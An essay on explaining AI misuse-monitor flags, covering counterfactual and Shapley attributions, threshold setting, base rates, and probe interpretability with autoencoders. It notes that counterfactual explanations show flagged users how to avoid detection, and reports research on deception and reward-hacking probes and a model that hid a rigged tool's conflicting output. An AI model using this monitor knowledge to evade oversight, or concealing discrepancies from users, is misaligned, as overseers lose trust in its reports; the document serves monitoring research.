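The flagged run in the three-fact example handled credentials (A), sent data outside (B) and lacked human approval (C). It scores 0.90. With a baseline in which all three facts are absent, the Shapley values are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10, and no change to the threshold affects them. The counterfactual explanations do change:

| Threshold | Sets of facts whose removal clears the flag |
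|---|---|
| 0.15 | {A, C} |
| 0.35 | {A} or {B, C} |
| 0.50 | {A} or {B} |
| 0.85 | {A} or {B} or {C} |

At a threshold of 0.50, removing either the credentials or the outgoing data is enough to clear the flag, because the first lowers the score to 0.20 and the second lowers it to 0.40. At 0.35, a score of 0.40 is still flagged, so removing the outgoing data works only if a human also approves the run. At 0.85, human approval alone is enough.

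The oddest result is at a threshold of 0.15, where outgoing data has a larger share of the score than the missing approval but isn't in the only set of factors whose removal clears the flag. Credentials alone score 0.30 and a missing approval alone scores 0.20, so both have to be fixed. Once the credentials are removed, outgoing data adds nothing to the score. A team that blocked outgoing transfers because of the attribution would remove the factor with the second-largest share and still be flagged.

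Attributing the flag rather than the score doesn't help much here either. At a threshold of 0.50, credentials and outgoing data get 0.5 each, and removing either one clears the flag. At 0.15, credentials and missing approval also get 0.5 each, but the team has to remove both to clear the flag.

### Tests against SHAP

Fernández-Loría and colleagues ran three case studies on real data and computed SHAP values for the decision wherever they could. One study used 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals fund each other's loans. They trained a model to predict defaults from 12 facts about each loan and borrower, then simulated a lender that refuses credit when the predicted risk is above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applications they examined, but an applicant couldn't learn from the ranking whether a smaller request would have been approved.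 A search for counterfactual explanations found six for one application and fifteen for another. The only explanation common to both was that the loan was too large.

They then lowered the second applicant's threshold by 2.5 percentage points and treated the loan amount and income as the only things the applicant could change. Under the original threshold, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough to change the decision, but the stricter threshold required both. SHAP gave each input a value of 0.5 under both thresholds.

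Another case study simulated an advertiser that targets the 1% of Facebook users most likely to be over 50, based on which of 10,822 pages they had liked. One targeted user was 34 and had liked 64 pages. In five runs of SHAP's sampling, only Paul McCartney's page was among the top three every time. The top three became stable with eight times as many samples. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and found five likes, and removing any single one would have kept the user from being targeted. One like was enough partly because the user's score of 42% was just above the threshold of 41.1%. A case further above its threshold would usually need a larger set.

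The system in the remaining study is the closest to a monitor with several components. A charity wants to write to the 5% of households with the highest expected donation. It calculates this by multiplying one model's probability of a donation by another model's estimate of the amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of amounts, which suggests that it counted against sending a letter. Yet all six counterfactual explanations that the search found for sending the letter included this feature. A team that combines a probe with a text classifier could be misled in the same way if it explained each component separately.

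Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one that shows what would change a decision, and they judge both kinds of explanation by that standard, so their comparison favours counterfactuals to some extent. They didn't test whether people understood one kind better than the other. SHAP's instability in the Facebook study also depended on how much computing time it was given. The loan result is harder to dismiss, because the shares were correct but still couldn't distinguish a lender who wanted one change from one who wanted two.

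Counterfactuals also depend on the choice of baseline. One refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than the lender would expect from similar applicants it approved. The loan was too large when the baseline was the average borrower, but when the baseline was similar approved applicants, the only explanation for the refusal was an income $32,568 below what the lender would expect.

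### Too many explanations

With 20 yes/no inputs, one flag can have as many as 184,756 counterfactual explanations. No reviewer will read them all, so software has to look for a few good ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a search that starts with the changes that lower the score most, adds inputs until the decision flips, and then checks whether any subset of those inputs would have been enough. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss some explanations. Users can influence which explanations come first by assigning a penalty to changing each input. In the Facebook study, the researchers gave obscure pages a high penalty, and the search returned slightly longer explanations made up of pages people would recognise.

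Whoever sets those costs also decides what the explanation leaves out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that this gives the decision maker a good deal of power over the person affected. Suppose a misuse monitor considers both a user's country and the wording of a message, and a change to either would have cleared the flag. If the company reports only the wording, its explanation is true but omits the factor the user would most want to challenge.

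Huang and Grote (2026) show in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that checking a decision for discrimination can require a very large number of tests. A rejected job applicant might have got an interview as a white man, even if changing only their race or only their sex would not have been enough. Ruling out discrimination therefore means testing combinations of changes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that the decision shouldn't depend on. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which did much to popularise the method, recommends giving people a varied set of explanations rather than only the closest one. Huang and Grote would also let people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

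That works well for an auditor or a reviewer inside the organisation. Giving a counterfactual explanation to the user who set off a misuse flag is riskier, because it also shows them how to avoid the next one. Barocas and colleagues point out that each extra explanation reveals more of the model, which businesses dislike for commercial reasons. An operator defending against attackers has a stronger reason to limit explanations.

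A language-model reviewer can't replace the search by proposing its own counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when language models rewrote a case to change their own verdict, they usually succeeded but changed far more than they needed to. When told to keep their edits as small as possible, they rarely changed the verdict.

### Explanations that describe impossible changes

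Some counterfactual explanations describe cases that could never happen. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) traces this to the assumption that a person can change one input without changing the others. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a borrower changes jobs to get the higher income they need. This resets their length of employment, which the lender also considers, so the application may fail again.

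Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose, as before, that an agent can't send data outside without an access key. The explanation {A} then refers to an impossible run, with outgoing data but no credentials. It still describes the monitor correctly, because anyone can enter that combination and see a score of 0.20. An engineer who plans to take away the agent's keys instead needs to know what the agent would do without them. Here the outgoing data would stop too, leaving a run that lacks only approval. That run also scores 0.20, so the advice happens to be sound.

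Fernández-Loría and colleagues respond by giving impossible changes an infinite penalty so that the search avoids them. This works for an input that nobody can change, such as a patient's sex, but less easily for inputs that change together. For those, *Algorithmic Recourse* proposes a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. Unlike a bank, a team that runs AI agents can also remove the permission in a test environment, rerun the agent several times, and score what it does.

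Filtering out unchangeable inputs can remove information that some people need. Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, where someone wants a better decision next time, from *contestability*, where someone wants the organisation to revisit the decision it has already made. An explanation such as "if you were in another country" doesn't help a person seeking recourse, but a person contesting a flag may need it. The engineer and the flagged customer should therefore get different selections from the same list.

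### Deriving a threshold from costs

How the threshold is chosen matters because it strongly affects the explanation. In the simplest case, the score is a *calibrated* probability, so that, for example, 30% of the cases with a score of 0.30 are risky. Let p be that probability, C_FP the loss from flagging a harmless case, and C_FN the loss from missing a risky one. Correct decisions incur no loss.

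Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to flag when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a needless review costs $20 and a missed incident costs $1,980, the threshold is 20/(20 + 1,980), or 1%. The system can therefore flag a case that is probably safe. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the loss would be so great if it weren't. The costs can also differ from case to case, as they do with card payments of different sizes, so an organisation could reasonably set a lower threshold for an agent that can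 delete a production database than for one that can only read documentation.

Working out the costs is harder than putting them into the formula. Elkan criticises a widely used set of German loan data whose cost table charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank has the same money after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal. A similar mistake in monitoring is to count review time only for false flags. If a reviewer spends $20 of time on each flag, true or false, and an undetected incident does $2,000 of damage, missing the incident costs $1,980 more than flagging it.

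### Scores that aren't probabilities

Most monitors' scores are not calibrated to the traffic they watch. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because harmful ones are so rare in real use. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the share of positive cases changes and nothing else does. It is easiest to state in terms of odds, p/(1 − p):

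new odds = old odds × (odds of a risky case in use) / (odds of a risky case in training)

If a monitor is trained on equal numbers of risky and safe runs, the training odds are 1, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9. If one run in 10,000 is risky in actual use, the odds become 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. A reviewer who reads "risk score: 0.90" as a 90% chance that the run is risky therefore overestimates the risk by a factor of about a thousand. To flag every run with at least a 1% chance of being risky, a team would have to set this monitor's threshold at about 0.99.

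*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, says a main reason to calibrate scores is that a team can then adjust its threshold directly when costs or base rates change. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that the cost formula gives no guarantee about error rates when the probabilities are poor. If the monitor still ranks cases in the right order, a team can instead try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, a method described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020).

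Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes in much this way. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on flagging ordinary prompts, 5 on missing attacks, and 2 on flagging harmless prompts that look like attacks. They almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, but they accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question. They had earlier used a weight of 1 for missed attacks, and raised it because the probes were missing so many. For the probe design they selected, the change cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the share of ordinary prompts flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%. The weights also influenced which of 100 trained copies they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

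Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate a weight of 50 and the missed-attack rate a weight of 5. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack changes its rate far more than one false alarm does. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, these weights count each missed attack about 1,000 times as heavily as each false alarm.

### Thresholds set by false alarms or by capacity

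Many organisations set a threshold by starting from the number of false alarms they can tolerate, rather than estimating the cost of a missed incident. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike does this with three thresholds for a monitor of LDAP queries. These queries look up users and machines on a company's network, and intruders use them to explore it. The low threshold catches as many malicious queries as possible while averaging less than one false alarm a day per customer, and the medium one allows less than half of one. The high threshold instead minimises false alarms while still catching at least 30% of malicious queries.

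In an example alert from this system, a query met the model's "high confidence threshold". This label refers to a setting that may miss up to 70% of malicious queries in exchange for fewer false positives. An analyst might misread it as meaning that the query is very likely malicious, but precision also depends on the base rate. The monitor in the earlier example had a precision of only 0.9% when one run in 10,000 was risky, but would reach 48% if one in 100 were.

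A threshold that meets its target on test data may not meet it in use. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audited systems that detect intruders from records of how programs and files interact. It found that a threshold fitted to harmless validation data doesn't necessarily produce a steady number of false alarms.

A third approach sets the threshold by how many cases people have time to review. If a team can check 1,000 sessions a week, it takes the 1,000 with the highest scores, and the lowest score among them is the threshold. The advertiser and the charity in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' case studies both worked this way. A threshold based on costs doesn't account for such limits. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that it depends only on the costs, whatever data comes in, so the paper's method adapts it to a limited resource.

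When the review budget limits flags to the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions each week, whether a session is flagged depends on how other sessions score. The same session, with the same score, can be flagged in a quiet week but not in a busy one. An explanation of the flag therefore has to include the fact that fewer than 1,000 other sessions scored higher, which a list of the session's own inputs can't show.

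### Base rates and missed cases

In that example, a million sessions produced 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours. For half of the flags to be true at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%. Reviewing only the top 1,000 flags would save most of that time, but even a perfect monitor couldn't then exceed 10% precision, because only 100 sessions are risky. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a 2000 paper on the same problem in intrusion detection, Stefan Axelsson's *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*.

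Raising the threshold reduces false flags but misses more risky sessions. Estimating how many it misses requires reviewing a sample from below the threshold, as OpenAI does with 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. The estimate can be very imprecise. In this example, the monitor misses 10 of the roughly 990,000 sessions it doesn't flag, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of them. When a sample of n sessions contains no risky ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For this sample, that allows for up to 297 missed sessions, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

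Sampling more heavily near the threshold makes better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose 20,000 sessions score just below it, and reviewers check 5,000 of these and find 2 risky ones. Each session checked represents four in that band, so the estimate is 8 risky sessions. Lowering the threshold to include the band would therefore add 20,000 flags and catch about 8 more risky sessions, or one in 2,500. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if missing a risky session is at least about 2,500 times as bad as a needless review.

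The other 5,000 reviews go to the remaining 970,000 sessions and find no misbehaviour, but there could still be up to 582 misses. Sampling near the threshold is good for finding near misses, but it can't find a new kind of misbehaviour that the monitor scores very low, the kind a safety team would most like to hear about.

### When session flags add up to a deployment flag

Organisations also have to decide when flags on individual sessions justify flagging the whole deployment. The simplest rule flags a deployment as soon as any of its sessions is flagged. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% per session and a deployment runs 1,000 harmless, independent sessions. The probability that none of them is flagged is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the rule has about a 63% chance of flagging this harmless deployment. With 100 sessions the chance is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

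Under this rule, an unflagged deployment can become flagged just because more people use it. An explanation that gives the words that raised the flagged session's score as the reason for the deployment's flag is therefore misleading, even though it describes the session accurately. The explanation should also include the number of sessions and how many false flags to expect from that many.

One alternative is to tighten the threshold for each session. Keeping the chance of a false deployment flag at 5% over 1,000 sessions requires a false positive rate of about 0.005% per session, and the monitor would probably miss many more risky sessions. Another alternative is to flag a deployment only after several of its sessions are flagged. A deployment with 1,000 harmless sessions should have one false flag on average, and would have five or more only about 0.4% of the time. A company that watches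 500 such deployments should still expect about two of them to reach five flags by chance.

These figures depend on the sessions being independent, and often they aren't. If an agent runs the same backup every night and the monitor mistakes it for theft, a month's work will contain 30 flags with one cause. Neither chance nor a dangerous agent is a good explanation for those flags. Grouping flags by their counterfactual explanations would help reveal the shared cause, since the same change would presumably clear all 30.

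Counterfactual explanations also work for the deployment's flag, with sessions in place of inputs. If five flagged sessions are enough to flag a deployment and it has six, no single session is responsible, because the flag stays if a reviewer dismisses one as a false positive. Removing any two clears the flag, which gives 15 explanations, one for each pair.

### How many flags survived review at Snowflake

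Snowflake, a cloud data platform company, has published figures from a monitor that reads records of AI agents' actions. The company looks mainly for people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised purposes. Its staff reviewed 610 flagged sessions from internal data, checking the original requests, the agents' actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Result of review | Sessions |
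|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

On these figures, precision was 3.4%, or 8% if all 28 unresolved cases turned out to be real. The numbers are Snowflake's own, and the company cautions that they don't represent accuracy in production, because its detector had selected the cases and its reviewers applied a conservative standard. The review included only flagged sessions, so the figures can't show how many risky sessions the detector missed.

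Most of the false flags were for legitimate work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that involved actions resembling an attack. An attribution for one of these flags could be faithful without helping the reviewer judge it, because the actions that raised the score really did occur and the reviewer needed to know whether anyone had authorised them. Snowflake also found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for this context, and it now plans to show reviewers the ownership, authorisation, scope of the request and effect before a case goes further.

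*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a very different figure for a Microsoft AI system that looks for threats that customers' other security tools have missed. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts, and 80.1% were correct. This doesn't show that Microsoft's detector is better than Snowflake's, because Microsoft's examines security incidents that are already under investigation, where real attacks are presumably much more common than in everyday engineering work. Customers also grade only a small share of alerts, and they may not choose them at random.

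### Telling the reviewer about the threshold

For the flagged run in the three-fact example, with the original threshold of 0.75, a useful note to the reviewer might read:

This run was flagged because it scored 0.90, above the threshold of 0.75. The security team set that threshold in September to keep flags on harmless runs below 1%. The score would have been 0.20 without the credentials and 0.40 without the outgoing data, so either change would have prevented the flag. With human approval, the score would have been 0.80, still above the threshold. Reviewers confirmed 6 of this monitor's last 200 flags.

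Reviewers need the threshold's value to check the counterfactuals. Naming the team lets anyone who disagrees with the setting know whom to contact, and the date helps reviewers judge whether the threshold is still appropriate. They need the reason for the threshold to interpret the flag. A threshold based on costs implies that someone judged this level of risk to be worth a review. One based on a false positive rate doesn't imply this, and one based on a budget means only that this run ranked high among those that arrived at the same time.

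The note conveys the margin by showing which changes would have moved the score across the threshold, because the bare difference, 0.15, would be hard to interpret. The function σ compresses probe scores near 1, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 can take a larger change in the activations than going from 0.50 to 0.60. A wide margin also isn't proof of danger, given what Snowflake found about confidence.

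Precision is the figure reviewers are least able to work out themselves, because each sees only some of the flags. A raw count is better than a percentage because it shows how small the sample is. With 6 out of 200, for example, the long-run precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If enough cases have been reviewed, the count should cover only flags of the same kind. In Microsoft's data, precision was 81.0% for alerts about what intruders do once inside a system and 72.9% for alerts about how they first got in, where the early signs often look like harmless but unusual logins.

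## Explaining flags that come from a model's internal activity

A linear probe's score comes from a weighted sum of activations, which is easy to divide among its inputs. With a baseline of zero, each activation's share of the sum is exactly the activation times its weight. These shares mean little to a reviewer, because the inputs are several thousand numbers, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, unlike "the agent handled credentials" in the three-fact example. To explain a flag, someone has to translate the numbers into recognisable terms, and the translation can lose or distort part of what the probe responded to.

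### Rewriting the score as a sum of features

The usual translator is a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is a *feature*. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so one that responds to passwords and API keys might get the label "credentials". If h is the model's list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

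h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. Most of the fᵢ are zero. (Many autoencoders also add a constant, which shifts every score equally.) Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights w gives

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use this formula to study what a probe responds to. The term w·dᵢ is the feature's *alignment* with the probe, which is the same in every case. The product fᵢ(w·dᵢ) is the feature's *contribution* to one particular score. Here is an invented example for a flagged run:

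| Feature | Alignment | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing an action | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Credentials | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| File transfers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Routine maintenance | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

The credentials feature contributed the most to the score, though it is only a third as aligned with the probe as the concealment feature. The concealment feature wasn't active in this run, so it added nothing. If the reviewer saw only the features most aligned with the probe, concealment would be at the top, and they might conclude that the agent was hiding something.

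The contributions add up to 1.5. Suppose the probe's actual value of w·h is 2.0 and its constant b is zero. Because σ always rises with its input, a threshold of 0.75 on the final score is equivalent to one of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, on w·h. Subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations lowers w·h by exactly feature i's contribution, so counterfactual explanations work for features as they do for facts. Removing the credentials feature would lower w·h to 0.8 and clear the flag, while removing the file-transfer feature would lower it only to 1.5, which is still above the threshold.

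These contributions compare the run with one in which the features are inactive. If the agent's job is to manage passwords, its credentials feature might average 3.5 in ordinary runs. Measured from that baseline, the feature contributes only 0.3 × (4 − 3.5) = 0.15. The other 1.05 of the original 1.2 is what the feature contributes in the agent's average run.

Explaining a flag from a probe that averages over tokens requires doing the same calculation at every token and averaging the contributions. For the Gemini probes that keep only the highest-scoring token, the calculation is needed at only one token per scoring unit.

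### What the features leave out

In the example, the features account for 1.5 of the 2.0. The missing 0.5 comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If e is that error, then

w·h = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·e

Anyone who has the probe and the autoencoder can calculate w·e for a given flag, and an explanation should include it because it can make up most of the score. Tiwari and colleagues tried to decompose a second probe, which distinguishes correct code from code that passes its visible tests by hard-coding the answers. On the model Qwen3-8B, the probe's margin was 3.84, of which the features accounted for 1.00 and the error for 2.84, or 74%.

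Removing 50 important features changed 32.7% of this probe's predictions when the probe ran on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, but only 2.1% when it ran on the real activations. A team that tested only the rebuilt activations would have believed its explanation. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that this autoencoder wasn't suitable for explaining the probe.

One way to avoid the problem is to train the probe on the features, so that they account for the whole score. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which such probes weren't consistently better than ordinary ones, so the benefit would be better explanations rather than better detection.

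The share of variance an autoencoder explains, the usual measure of its quality, is a poor guide to how much of a probe's score it will miss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a few activations that are far larger than the rest. In many models, these outliers put most of the variance along a single direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild almost perfectly. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that misses a third of everything else still explains about 99.7% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. A probe for deception or misuse may well depend mostly on activity outside that direction.

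The outliers also affect which features rank highest. Delisle and Tan trained each autoencoder several times from different random starting points and ranked its features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The dominant direction can be built from many different combinations of features, and each run learns a different one. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

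Their ranking measures how much features matter to the model's predictions, so a ranking by contribution to a probe could be more stable or less. But even the randomly picked features failed to recur about 40% to 50% of the time in these models. If a flag's explanation depends on one named feature, the explanation is worth checking by decomposing the same activations with a second autoencoder to see whether a similar feature appears.

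### What the probe responds to and what the model uses

Even if the decomposition is accurate and the credentials feature did produce the flag, we can't necessarily infer that the feature caused the agent's action. Tiwari and colleagues tested this kind of inference on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Delisle and Tan found that Gemma-2-9B was among the models least affected by the outlier problem, with about 90% of its top features recurring, which makes it a favourable case for autoencoders.

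The researchers gave the model 1,600 statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it said True or False. Their probe was a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They took the activations at layer 20, just before the answer, and ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways:

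- By alignment with the probe, ignoring its sign: |w·dᵢ|.
- By how sensitive the answer was to the feature. They took the model's internal score for True minus its score for False, calculated how fast this difference changed with fᵢ, and averaged the size of that gradient over the statements.

Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 that the answer was most sensitive to. For the top 200, the overlap was 22. Chance alone would have produced overlaps of about 0.6 and 2.4, so the two rankings are related, but nearly nine in ten of the top features in each were missing from the top of the other.

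A gradient describes only small changes, so Tiwari and colleagues also removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations at layer 20, then let the model finish its answer. They used sets of 23 features and averaged the results over five runs. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1.0% for random features. The model still answered True or False every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. When they chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, with 28 features in each set, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, a smaller gap between the first two groups.

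They also compared more ways of choosing features, with 16 in each set:

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

To choose features by contribution, the researchers searched for a small set whose contributions reproduced the probe's score across all the statements. Only 3 of the 16 features they found were also among the 16 most aligned with the probe. Removing these 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1%. Much of the mismatch between the probe and the model therefore comes from choosing features by alignment, which ignores whether a feature is ever active. Tiwari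 and colleagues draw the same conclusion, although their title suggests a more general failure. Ranking features by contribution explains the probe better and, in this experiment, the model too.

Even so, about 82% of answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the whole direction. For those answers, a perfect explanation of the probe's score wouldn't have explained what the model said. The answers that changed also show how easily someone could misread a feature's label. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that were high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model towards saying "True", and removing them didn't make it more honest.

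An explanation can therefore accurately describe why the probe raised a flag without explaining why the model acted as it did. That may be enough for a reviewer who suspects a false alarm, because it can show that the probe reacted to harmless talk about passwords. An investigator who wants to know why the agent sent the keys needs an experiment on the agent, such as removing the credentials feature and checking whether the agent still sends them.

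The evidence comes from one small model, one layer, one autoencoder, one main probe and a task with a one-word answer. An agent choosing among tools may use its internal features quite differently, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

The choice of probe could matter as much as the choice of model. Tiwari and colleagues left out a standard logistic regression probe because its most heavily weighted features depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. A probe trained with a weak penalty shared about 23 of its top 30 features with a probe trained without one, while a probe trained with a strong penalty shared only about 4. All three probes classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly. Two probes can therefore agree on nearly every case and still have very different explanations, as one would expect from *The Attribution Impossibility* when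 inputs are correlated.

### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

A decomposition into features can show that a credentials feature was active at the layer the probe reads, but not what activated it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., August 2026) traces the score further back. Its method replaces the main nonlinear parts of the model with *transcoders*, networks that reproduce each part's output as a sum of a few features. The remaining connections are simple enough for software to trace how much each feature adds to later ones. This produces a graph of influences that ends in a chosen target, which is normally the next token but here is the probe's score.

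They illustrate the difference with a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model continues the text with the harmless word "removed". A graph that ends in this word explains the safe continuation, while one that ends in a toxicity probe's score explains how the model recognised the quotation as toxic. A toxicity flag on this text might accurately reflect what the model had read, even though the model wrote nothing toxic.

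Palit and colleagues then removed features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time and moved the toxicity score by less than 1.

The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal had almost no effect on the score. The weaker separation fits with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that a truth direction affects some answers. The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, since a feature that doesn't affect it could still affect what an agent does ten steps later.

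### Features that detect the topic

The graphs also let Palit and colleagues look at which features made each probe work. Several of them responded to something other than the property in the probe's name:

- *Sentiment.* The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative film reviews. It seems to detect that the text is a review. Another responded to positive superlatives, even when they were part of a name.
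- *Truthfulness.* One of the strongest signs of falsehood was a feature that responds to place names. The false statements in the data included many geographical mix-ups, such as "The capital of France is Berlin".
- *Reasoning.* A feature that appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts, and of no simple recall prompts, responded to two-way comparisons such as "formal or casual".

The toxicity probe relied heavily on two features in the model's first layer, one for insults about people's intelligence and sanity and one for expletives and slurs. Both relate to toxicity, but a probe that depends on them works much like a list of offensive words.

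The models in this study have only one to two billion parameters, and a transcoder can merge or miss features just as an autoencoder can. But the same thing could happen in a larger model, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the examples of credential theft all involve cloud servers and the harmless examples don't, a probe can do well on them by detecting cloud servers. "The cloud-server feature contributed most" would then be a faithful explanation of the flag, and useful because it shows what is wrong with the probe.

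The opposite mistake is to name such a feature after the property. A reviewer who sees "falsehood feature: high" has no reason to suspect that the feature responds to place names. Checking the feature's activity on harmless texts about the same topic would reveal this. These texts would also make a better baseline, because a feature that is equally active on harmless and harmful texts would then get a share of about zero.

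Probes for rare misbehaviour are especially prone to this problem because developers have so few real examples to train them on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with as few as one positive example. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

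Having many negatives helps training rule out features that are common in harmless text, but not a feature that all the positives share and the negatives lack. The experiments hint at this problem. When the researchers used a language model to double the number of positives, detection improved about as much as if they had doubled the real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many positives made detection worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's writing style. Good test results wouldn't reveal such a shortcut if it also worked on the test examples, but a decomposition into features might.

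Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim say that success in detecting it doesn't guarantee that probes will detect new and complex forms of misalignment. Before deploying a probe trained on three incidents, a team should decompose its score on ordinary traffic and look for features that reflect the setting of those incidents more than the misbehaviour.

### Putting activations into words

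An autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of the features in its dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces ordinary sentences. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

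‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of texts and then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. The finished systems explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced this figure, so the descriptions probably don't contain much hidden information in their exact wording.

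Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

In another case, testers told Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, rather than planned to deceive. A separate tracing method supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

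Unfortunately, the verbaliser also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. False claims about the input were common, and training didn't make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some patterns that help a reader judge a description:

- Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names, quotations or other specifics.
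- Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are more likely to be true.
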